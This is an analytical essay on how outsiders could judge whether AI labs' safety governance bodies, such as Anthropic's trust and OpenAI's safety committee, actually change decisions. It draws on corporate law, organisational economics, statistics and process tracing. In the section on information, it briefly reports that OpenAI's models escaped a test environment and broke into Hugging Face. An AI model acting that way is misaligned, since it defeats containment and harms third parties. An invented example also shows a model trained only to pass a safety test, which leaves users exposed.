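# What evidence could show whether an AI lab's safety governance mechanism works

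## What are these governance devices, and what would it mean for one to work?

Governance devices are legal or organisational arrangements meant to make a company weigh safety against profit. The two can conflict at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Labs make their money by releasing models, and some labs also warn that a sufficiently capable model could do severe harm. Two of the largest labs have set up unusual governance bodies. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent, and a committee of the parent's board has the authority to halt the release of a model.

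Anthropic describes its trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Customers, regulators and job applicants cannot attend the meetings that would show whether this is true. The question reached a wider audience when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked who "actually gets to say no" when commercial pressure and the company's mission conflict. To judge whether somebody can say no, does so, and whether that helps, an outsider needs to know what these bodies are and needs a definition of success strict enough that a device could fail it.

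### The devices

The most common device is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by what the company does. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has allowed the form since 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware examples that are publicly traded or about to be. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, are both public benefit corporations.

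The duty is loose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to stockholders. An informed and disinterested director meets the duty unless no person of sound judgement would have approved the decision.

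A Delaware court applied that last protection in July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Stockholders of a student lender had sued over a rescue financing that could raise two creditors' stake from about 25% to about 85%. The judge dismissed the suit, in part because the plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the public benefit. The same protection would seem to cover a lab's board whether it releases a risky model after an informed discussion or holds it back. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it conceded that the public benefit corporation form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public.

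A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit company. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. It held 26% of OpenAI Group's equity when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Unlike ordinary companies, charities have an outside supervisor, the state attorney general. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's arrangements comes from conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained during the restructuring.

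In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can take them to court for neglecting it. A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, has no such people, and its trustees serve a stated purpose instead. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers on the design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can hold the trustees to that purpose. They do not list the public, whose benefit the trust exists to protect.

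Special share classes carry more votes than other shares, fewer votes, or votes only on particular matters. Founders have long used them to keep control after selling most of the stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share structure to those of such founders and of the New York Times. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, describes five classes.

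| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | General matters, one vote a share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote, including the directors whom the trust does not elect |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
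| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |

OpenAI Group also has special shares. Its powerful class is Class N, which the Foundation holds and which carries the right to appoint the board. The Foundation and the trust both elect directors through such shares. A special class can entrench a mission or a founder, and at Anthropic it does some of each.

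The remaining two devices are groups of people with assigned responsibilities. A board safety committee is a group of directors who oversee safety on the board's behalf, such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An internal safety advisory group is made up of employees. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The group works under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an example of a safety framework, which is a lab's written policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

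### Four kinds of power

The titles of these bodies are a poor guide to their powers, which fall into four kinds. A single body may hold powers of several kinds.

Some governance bodies, such as trusts, can choose and remove a company's directors. A trust with this power influences decisions through the directors it chooses and need not rule on any model itself. Anthropic argued in 2023 that directors who answer to both its trust and its stockholders will have an incentive to balance the interests of the two. If that is right, the power affects directors' decisions even before the trust uses it. But replacing a director is a slow way to influence a launch that may be days away, because a new director needs time to learn the job.

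A power to veto or halt lets its holder block a decision directly. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI allows the Safety and Security Committee to require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. Other vetoes protect the governance device from being dismantled. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most kinds of new shares that carry the right to vote on directors.

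These devices also include a right to receive information. The chair of OpenAI's committee may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and receives the information that board regularly receives. Anthropic's trustees get advance notice of certain major actions and may request information they reasonably need, though Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer information.

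The weakest power is to advise, because nobody has to follow the advice. OpenAI's internal group makes recommendations to the chief executive or someone he designates. Anthropic says its trust advises the board and the company's leadership, in addition to selecting directors.

Sorting the powers this way shows gaps that the word "oversight" can hide. For example, a body that elects most of the directors may have no say over a particular release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that such a decision go to the board.

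### Formal and real authority

Someone can also have the right to make a decision without controlling it. The standard treatment of this problem, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A person with formal authority lacks real authority when they know less than the person who makes the proposal.

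Their model has a superior, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects. Each spends effort on finding out what the possible projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one cannot tell a good project from a terrible one, so if the subordinate is informed she accepts his suggestion, and he in effect decides. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

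$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $B$ is what her favourite project would bring her, $g_P(E)$ is the cost of learning, and $\alpha$, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how far their interests agree: his favourite project brings her $\alpha B$ on average.

In an invented example, a board committee is the superior and a lab's management is the subordinate, with $E = 0.2$ and $e = 0.9$. The committee has the formal right to decide in every case, but it really decides in only 20% of them. Management's choice goes through in 72%, and nobody proposes anything in the other 8%.

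The formula also implies that the superior gains $B(1 - e\alpha)$ from being informed, an amount that shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. With $e$ at 0.9, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that gain from 0.55 to 0.19 of $B$. A safety committee that trusts management therefore has little reason to investigate. Yet $\alpha$ is an average over all decisions, and a safety body is most useful when safety and the company's commercial interest favor different decisions. A long run of easy agreement teaches the committee to stop looking, and such a conflict may come later.

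According to Aghion and Tirole, real authority shifts to subordinates when one superior has too many matters to handle, when decisions cannot wait, or when several superiors share the right to intervene or must exercise it unanimously. They note that company directors who first get involved when they receive the annual report usually have to rubber-stamp it. When subordinates' aims differ enough from their superior's, they tell her less if she has formal authority to overrule them, because they fear how she would use the information. Employees might therefore be more guarded with a committee that has the power to halt releases.

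The model assumes that an uninformed superior accepts proposals because, on average, the subordinate's favourites do her some good. This fits AI safety badly, because a safety committee may face a proposal whose worst outcome outweighs the benefits of many successful launches. Refusing until it is informed is then a better bet than approving blind. Whether the committee can do so depends on the default. If nothing ships without its approval, management has to wait while the committee gets the information it needs. If everything ships unless it objects, the launch goes ahead before the committee knows enough to object. OpenAI's memorandum with California refers to "an effective approval right", and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that requests for more data before a final review ended up delaying AI models.

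For AI labs, the distinction needs to be a little broader. A body's formal power is what the charter, contract or policy permits it to do. Its actual power is what it can do and sustain, given who depends on whom. That depends heavily on both knowledge and how much investors, and staff who can resign, will tolerate.

### Five conditions

A governance device works if it leads the company to take a safer course in a hard case than it would otherwise have taken. This requires power, information, willingness, durability and effect.

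A governance body needs the power to change the specific decision at issue. Authority over releases, for example, may not extend to how a lab tests an unreleased model or uses it internally.

It must also learn of the hard case in time to act. OpenAI announced in 2024 that company leadership would brief the Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee hears about a danger at least partly from the people it oversees. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, could not tell from public information whether the committee had known about the earlier containment failures. It also found no evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff.

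Willingness is harder to observe. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Both labs have tried to limit the influence of profit. Anthropic's trustees hold no financial stake. OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to balance interests. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the restructuring terms also call for at least two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. These measures remove some reasons for not acting, but they cannot ensure that directors or trustees will be willing to stop a product their colleagues have spent a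 year building.

The device's act then has to last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days. A device can also lose its powers through lawful amendment. Anthropic's trust began with a provision that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the 2026 terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

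Finally, the act has to make the outcome safer. A delay helps if somebody uses the time to fix the fault, but it helps much less if a rival ships an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Mowshowitz summarizes Anthropic's position on slowing frontier development as saying that it must happen across the industry "or it's no good".

An invented case shows how a device can meet four conditions and still fail. A lab's tests suggest that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The safety committee has the right to halt the launch. The head of testing tells its members about the results nine days beforehand, and they vote to halt. Investors complain and two executives threaten to leave, but the halt stands for ten weeks. During those weeks, engineers train the model to refuse the questions in the test. The model passes the second time, the committee lifts the halt,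 and within a month users discover that rewording the questions gets the model to give the old answers again. The committee met the conditions of power, information, willingness and durability, but its halt left the public no safer.

Because all five conditions must hold together, moderate doubt about each adds up to serious doubt about the whole. Suppose a body had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, given that it had met the ones before. Its chance of meeting all five would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The figures are arbitrary, but they show why a well-drafted charter should only partly reassure an outsider, since it settles most of the first condition and part of the fourth.

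A device can work without a dramatic vote, though. If executives expect the committee to object, they may fix the model before proposing a launch. The conditions still apply in that case, but they depend on what executives believe the committee would find out, do and enforce.

### Three claims

Someone who says a device "works" may mean that it exists as described, that it changes decisions, or that it reduces risk. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

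Charters, share terms and contracts, along with a check that the seats are filled, can settle much of whether a governance device exists. This evidence is now fairly good for Anthropic's trust. Anthropic announced in 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board, and anyone can compare the names. Whether OpenAI's preparedness team still exists is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team the month before, and OpenAI answered that the team remains. The scope of the approval right held by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is also uncertain. The right rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security".

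Evidence that a mechanism exists is also the easiest kind for outside raters to score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 75% for having a governing body beyond its board that oversees decisions. It supported the score with quotations from the safety policy then in force, under which executives would share a deployment decision with the trust before going ahead and would consult it on policy changes. These passages show that a channel existed on paper, but not what the trustees said through it or whether anyone changed a plan as a result.

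To show that a device changes decisions, an outsider would need to know what management intended before the body stepped in and what management did afterwards. Dated launch plans, board minutes, drafts marked with the committee's objections, and testimony from people who were present can all help establish this. In the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. That is evidence for the second claim, and far better evidence than a charter. But it leaves open what the company would have done without the device, since management might have been about to postpone those launches anyway. Financial auditors routinely distinguish how a control is designed from how it operates. The 2004 auditing standard on companies' financial controls published by the SEC, the US securities regulator, had separate headings for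 testing whether a control's design is effective and whether its operation is.

The claim that a device reduces risk is about models and the world, so governance records are only indirect evidence for it. The relevant evidence is technical, such as whether the safeguards the committee demanded held up when outsiders attacked them, and whether the lab closed the security hole during the delay or the model leaked first. In the invented case above, honest minutes would prove the first two claims, but only the users' rewordings would have revealed that the third was false.

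Scholars of organisations call a gap between what an organisation has adopted on paper and what its people do *policy–practice decoupling*. Where it exists, the second claim fails. The third fails under *means–ends decoupling*, when people's actions don't achieve what they were supposed to. The review *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* argues that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two. It also argues that, where the link between means and ends is hard to see, the recognisable symptoms are increasingly complex internal structures, endless reform, and a drift of resources away from the core goal. The link is hard to see in AI safety because nobody can yet measure precisely how much a given safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Even if a lab is sincere about every committee it adds and every policy it revises, those changes would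 be weak evidence of whether its models are becoming safer.

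## Why does a record without incidents prove so little?

To claim that a governance mechanism changed a company's decisions is to compare what the company did, which outsiders can partly observe, with what it would have done without the mechanism, which nobody can observe. If no model from a lab has ever caused a catastrophe, the record looks the same whether the reason is its safety committee, its founders, its engineers, luck, or that none of its models was capable of causing one.

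### The missing counterfactual

Researchers in other fields can estimate a counterfactual, most cleanly by random assignment. If a regulator could randomly choose which of two hundred labs got a trust, the labs with and without trusts would differ on average only in that respect, and we could attribute a large difference in their conduct to the trusts. But founders and investors decide which labs get trusts, and there are far fewer than two hundred frontier labs.

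A regression can compare companies without random assignment by adjusting for the ways in which they differ. This requires far more companies than differences to adjust for. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a company halted a launch, a common rule of thumb is to have about ten halted launches for every factor in the analysis. There are only a few frontier labs, and they differ in founders, investors, products, size and country, so several explanations would fit their few halted launches equally well.

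Economists designed a third method, the synthetic control, for cases where only one place or organisation received the treatment. Abadie (2021), who helped develop it, uses German reunification as an example. To estimate how West Germany's economy would have grown without reunification, he and his colleagues built a weighted average of other countries that resembled it beforehand: 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. Their estimate of the effect is the gap that opened after 1990 between this average and West Germany's actual economy.

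A synthetic Anthropic would combine data from similar companies that lack such a mechanism. Abadie lists what the method requires, and AI labs meet almost none of the requirements. The comparison companies must not have adopted a similar mechanism, which rules out OpenAI, the closest match. They must also resemble Anthropic, but according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the few other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller. No part of the treatment, here the governance mechanism, may begin early, but Anthropic has been committed to humanity's benefit since its founding, so there is no earlier period without that commitment to match. Finally, one company's treatment must not affect the others, but a delay at one lab changes the competitive pressure on its rivals.

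Abadie also warns that researchers cannot distinguish a small effect on a single unit from other shocks to it. The West Germany study at least used yearly figures for output per person, whereas no comparable figure exists for how carefully a lab makes decisions.

Even a much longer list of labs would not solve the selection problem. Founders who already worry about AI risk are the most likely to hand power to a trust, and they would probably run a cautious company without one. Suppose a lab with a trust delays eight of its ten riskiest launches and a lab without one delays three. If the first lab's founders would have delayed seven launches anyway, the trust accounts for one delay, not the five that the comparison suggests. Research on ordinary boards has the same problem despite its large samples. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*,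 suggest reading many such studies as reflecting both how companies choose directors and what difference those directors make.

Selection can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Some of the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee come from conditions that two attorneys general obtained, and officials may press hardest on the companies that worry them most. A mechanism that outsiders impose on a reckless company could do a lot of good and still leave that company with a worse record than a cautious rival that has no mechanism. An observer who doesn't know why a company adopted its mechanism can't tell in which direction the comparison is distorted.

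### Silence and deterrence

A body that never blocks anything may be so strong that nobody brings it a bad proposal, or so weak that it would let one through. Alexander Hamilton saw both possibilities when he defended the American president's proposed veto in *The Federalist 73* (1788). He wrote that the veto would often have a "silent" though "forcible" effect, because people who expect opposition hold back from what they would otherwise rush into. But he also thought a president was more likely to use the veto too little than too much. Even the British king, with all his influence, had not refused a bill for a long time. Hamilton expected such a king to stop an unwelcome bill before it reached him so that he would never have to refuse it openly. There would have been no refusals to count, whether the king was managing Parliament behind the scenes or had given up opposing bills.

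Competition regulators face this problem when they try to justify their budgets. In *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) observes that a perfect regime would deter every harmful merger, so its measured direct impact would be zero. A regime that did nothing would have the same measured impact.

Surveys offer one way to tell the two apart. In those that the CMA cites, companies abandoned between 4% and 18% of mergers because they expected the authorities to object, and restructured another 2% to 15%. The ranges are wide, and the CMA cautions that survey answers are not observed behavior. A column on the economics site VoxEU adds that one of the surveys covered only deals on which companies took outside legal advice, so it missed any that executives dropped on their own.

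Stronger evidence came from removing a check. In December 2000 the United States raised the deal size above which companies had to submit a merger for review, from $15 million to $50 million. According to the CMA (2025), a 2019 study by Wollmann found that investigations of deals under the new threshold fell from around 150 a year to almost none, while mergers between competitors in that range rose sharply. The review had been deterring those mergers. Wollmann could detect this because the change exempted some deals and left others under review. A lab with only one safety committee would have to suspend it and wait to see whether incidents increased.

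Defenders of a mechanism with no recorded incidents can reply that deterrence leaves evidence. If executives rework a proposal because they expect an objection, an earlier version should exist somewhere. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government requests to conduct surveillance, shows that this reply can be right. The court approved over 99% of final applications, but its presiding judge, Walton, explained in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that the government altered many applications before filing them and withheld others, often after learning that a judge would not approve. Over three months in 2013, the court found that 24.4% of matters had changed substantively because of its questions or actions.

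Outsiders learned that figure because senators had asked about the court's practices and the court had just begun to count. Most of the exchanges were informal, and many were telephone calls between staff. Walton conceded that deciding whether the court alone had caused a change could be a judgement call. His court keeps its lawyers' written analyses and its judges' notes on each application. An outsider can't assume that a lab's safety committee keeps comparable records.

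At a lab, the traces might be a launch date that slipped, a draft safety report with a committee member's questions in the margin, or a message telling engineers to fix a fault before the committee hears of it. The company owns all of these and has commercial and legal reasons to keep them private. It also has little wish to publish proof that it nearly launched something unsafe. If it does publish some, it can choose the ones that make the committee look effective. Some deterrence leaves no trace, as when a manager never proposes a launch because she expects to lose the argument.

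A lack of traces therefore counts against a mechanism only if somebody had a good chance of finding them. Medical researchers apply a similar rule to reports that a drug caused no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) sets out two questions about such reports: how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied for how long. It also states that detecting no adverse events does not show that a drug is harmless. Outsiders have had little chance to search inside a lab, and they do not know how many hard cases there were to find.

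### What a few passed tests can establish

With full access, an outsider might be able to confirm that a mechanism had passed every test so far, meaning every hard case that required the body to act. Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret clean records like this. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the rule in 1983 with examples such as a surgeon's perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states that after $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

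The derivation is short. If a device fails each test with probability $p$, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The bound is the failure rate at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The shortcut $3/n$ works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives this shortcut for more than 30 trials. Labs will have far fewer trials, so they need the exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives for small medical trials.

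| Tests passed, with no failures | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Above 100%, so no use |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

A device that passes three tests out of three could thus still fail more often than it succeeds. According to its chair's testimony, OpenAI's committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Counting both requests as passed tests, which is generous, would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 78%. Getting that bound below 10% would take 29 passes in a row, or nearly three centuries at one hard case a decade.

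Those bounds are also optimistic, since the formula treats the trials as independent and alike. That may be roughly true of a surgeon's patients, but not of a board's conflicts with its chief executive, which involve many of the same people each time. A board that barely survived the first conflict may also avoid a second. Winkler and colleagues show that when there are no failures, the result depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. After ten trials without a failure, the upper bound can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of several supposedly neutral assumptions the analyst picks. They recommend using whatever is already known about the risk and stating it candidly.

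Someone must also decide what counts as a failure. On space shuttle flights before the loss of Challenger in 1986, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the loss, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986). The standard for turbine blades in the main engines also shifted, until a crack no longer counted as a failure and only a complete fracture did. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. A safety committee that waives a requirement and sees no harm follow could make the same mistake, and its members may find the next waiver easier to grant.

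### How far quiet years should move a belief

Outsiders usually know only that they saw no incidents. They rarely have even a list of tests the mechanism passed, and in a year without incidents it may not have been tested at all.

The figures in this example are illustrative. A hard case arises with probability 0.1 in any year. When one does, a working device visibly intervenes 80% of the time. A hollow device does so 10% of the time, perhaps because its members object for show. The chance of a visible intervention in a given year is then 0.08 if the device works and 0.01 if it is hollow, and the chances of three quiet years in a row are

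$$0.92^3 \approx 0.78 \quad\text{(works)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^3 \approx 0.97 \quad\text{(hollow)}$$

An observer who initially gave the device a 50% chance of working should now put the probability at $0.78/(0.78+0.97)$, or about 45%. Three years of silence have lowered it by five points. At this rate, it would take about 19 silent years to reach 20%.

The result depends heavily on how often hard cases arise.

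| Chance of a hard case each year | Chance of three quiet years if the device works | Chance if it is hollow | Belief that it works, from a start of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 97% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 91% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 86% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 73% | 1% |

If a hard case arose every year, three years of silence would nearly prove that the device does not work, provided the other figures are right. If more capable models bring more conflicts between safety and revenue, a quiet year now is stronger evidence than a quiet year was in 2023. But outsiders do not know how often hard cases arise. An observer who starts out thinking that one hard case a year and a 0.1 chance of one each year are equally likely ends with a belief of about 32% that the device works. The same silence raises the probability of the lower rate to about 70%, so the quiet may partly reflect a lack of hard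 cases.

The assumption that a working device visibly intervenes in 80% of hard cases matters just as much. A device that works mainly through deterrence might visibly intervene in only 5% of them, because executives deal with the rest beforehand. With one hard case a year, three quiet years would then raise a 50% belief that the device doesn't work to only 54%. So a company's critics and defenders can each cite the same quiet record as evidence for their side without making an arithmetic error. To settle the dispute, they would have to agree, before looking at the record, on how often a working device should visibly intervene.

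### Cheap tests and costly ones

These calculations treat every hard case as equally hard. But a milder test is weaker evidence, as Feynman's data on the space shuttle's engines show. The engines had mostly flown at 104% of their rated power, and NASA planned to run later flights at 109%. Data on the blade material suggested that cracks would appear in about half the time at the higher setting, so a second at 104% counted as only half a second at 109%. Feynman noted that nobody had studied the uncertainty in this conversion.

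Nobody knows how to convert a governance mechanism's results in easy cases into an estimate of how it would perform in hard ones. A committee may delay a minor release by a week when the engineers wanted the extra time anyway. It is much harder to hold back a flagship model for six months while a competitor ships and investors complain. The first kind of test is weak because an ineffective committee would usually pass it too. If, to use invented numbers, a working mechanism passes an easy test 95% of the time and an ineffective one 80%, a pass raises a 50% belief that the mechanism works to only 54%. If a working mechanism passes a hard test 60% of the time and an ineffective one 5%, a single pass raises that belief to 92%. Ten easy passes in a row would raise it to 85% if they were independent. They are not, because an ineffective committee that can agree to one short delay can probably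 agree to ten.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made the same point about Anthropic shortly before its listing. ABC News reported that she expects the real test to come if the public benefit becomes costly, and that she wonders whether labs will rethink some of their guardrails as competition grows, including from Chinese open-source models. Anthropic has had public stockholders, who can sell as soon as they dislike a delay, only since that listing. Its trust's earlier record comes from years when a refusal may have cost the company less.

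## How can evidence from a single case be weighed?

Historians, doctors and detectives often explain single events without a control group. A detective, for example, can ask what each suspect would have left behind if guilty, and then look for it. Political scientists call the disciplined form of this reasoning "process tracing", which means testing rival explanations of one case by looking for the traces each should have left. Evaluators have used it when they had nothing to compare a programme with. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) draws on an early example, an assessment of Oxfam's contribution to advancing universal health care in Ghana. The method suits governance mechanisms at AI labs because there is only one of each.

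### Rival explanations and their traces

An outsider might see a lab postpone a model by two months shortly after its safety committee reviews it. The committee may have forced the delay, but management may have decided on it before the committee met, or the engineers may have found a fault unrelated to safety.

Before opening any files, the outsider then works out what each explanation implies. If the committee forced the delay, there should be a launch plan with the old date, then a record of the committee's objection, then a revised plan. If management had already decided, the new date should appear in internal messages from before the meeting. If an ordinary fault caused the delay, there should be bug reports, and the committee's papers should hardly mention the fault. Because so much depends on the order of events, *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) stresses careful description.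 A researcher has to know the situation at several specific moments before she can trace how one led to the next.

The rival explanations need to be specific. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against him if the only other suspect is a stranger, who is unlikely to have had it. It is much weaker evidence if the other suspect is his bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. "He didn't do it" covers both possibilities, so nobody can say how probable the glove would be if he didn't do it. "The mechanism doesn't work" is just as vague, because it covers several explanations that would each leave different evidence. Management might ignore the governance body, the body might never learn what it needs to know, or the founders might be so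 cautious that the body has nothing to add.

### Four kinds of test

Some traces are stronger evidence than others. Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts predictions by two properties. A prediction is certain if the explanation can hardly be true without it, and unique if no other plausible explanation makes it. Both properties are matters of degree, and combining high and low levels of each gives four tests.

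A *hoop test* uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but many innocent people were there too. One hoop for a trust is whether its charter gives it a power to remove directors that others cannot easily revoke. Without that power, it is hard to see how the trust could prevail in a hard case, but a trust that has it may never use it.

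A *smoking-gun test* uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. Someone holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is very probably the killer, though witnesses rarely catch a killer that way. The equivalent for a governance device is a documented refusal that lasted despite the chief executive's opposition. A hollow device, which exists on paper while management makes the decisions, would almost never produce such a record. A working device might not produce one either, perhaps because no hard case has come up or the company kept the refusal quiet.

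A *doubly decisive test* uses a prediction that is both certain and unique. If a bank's security camera films the robbers' faces, the film is enough to convict them and clear everyone else. The closest equivalent for a lab would be the complete file on a known hard case, including management's original plan, the governance body's deliberations and what the company then did. Outsiders almost never get such a file. Single tests this strong are rare in social science generally, as Collier notes, but several weaker tests together can sometimes be as decisive.

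A *straw in the wind* is evidence that is neither certain to appear if a mechanism works nor unique to mechanisms that work. Suppose a trust appoints directors with long careers in public service. A trust that works would probably choose such people, but so would a company that only wanted to look responsible.

People with different prior beliefs can treat the same evidence as different kinds of test. Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a savage blow to the head kills a racehorse trainer and one suspect is a timid man. A reader who believes a timid man could never strike such a blow will treat the suspect's timidity as a failed hoop test and rule him out, while a reader who thinks it merely unlikely will treat his timidity as a straw in the wind. Similarly, an outsider who thinks a committee can win arguments through its public reputation should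 not dismiss it for having weak legal powers.

Early accounts of process tracing called passing a hoop test necessary, and passing a smoking-gun test sufficient, for accepting an explanation. In *Process Tracing with Bayes*, Bennett (2014) withdrew his own earlier wording to that effect. No test can confirm an explanation or rule it out with complete certainty, because evidence can be mistaken or inaccessible and there may be a better explanation that nobody has thought of.

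### The tests in numbers

Bayes' rule replaces the four labels with a continuous scale. If $W$ is the hypothesis that a device works, $H$ the hypothesis that it is hollow, and $E$ a piece of evidence, then

$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(H\mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid H)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the device works given the evidence. They equal the prior odds, the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the device works as if it is hollow. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to estimate the two probabilities in that ratio by imagining a world where one hypothesis is true, asking how surprising the evidence would be there, and then doing the same for the other hypothesis.

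The figures in the following example are illustrative. An outsider starts with a 30% belief that a trust works and, for now, considers only one alternative, that it is hollow. Her prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. She thinks a working trust has a 0.95 chance of holding a removal power that is hard to revoke. For a hollow trust she says 0.60, because lawyers can draft a strong charter for a weak body. If she reads the charter and finds the power, the odds become

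$$0.43\times\frac{0.95}{0.60}\approx 0.68$$

which is a probability of about 40%. If the power is missing, she uses the chances of its being missing, 0.05 and 0.40, and her belief falls to 5%.

She then considers the smoking-gun test on its own, again starting from 30%. She puts the chance of finding a documented refusal that lasted at 0.20 if the trust works and 0.01 if it is hollow. Finding one multiplies the odds by 20 and raises her belief to 90%. Not finding one multiplies them by 0.80/0.99 and lowers her belief only to 26%. The table adds figures for the other two tests, which are also invented.

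| Test | What the outsider looks for | Chance of finding it if the trust works | Chance if it is hollow | Belief if found, from 30% | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Directors with public-service careers | 0.60 | 0.45 | 36% | 24% |
| Hoop | Removal power that is hard to revoke | 0.95 | 0.60 | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | Refusal over the chief executive's objection that lasted | 0.20 | 0.01 | 90% | 26% |
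| Doubly decisive | A complete file on a hard case, showing that the trust changed the decision | 0.90 | 0.02 | 95% | 4% |

On the outsider's own figures, her chance of finding the smoking gun is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 7%. Most likely she won't find it, and her belief will fall by a few percentage points.

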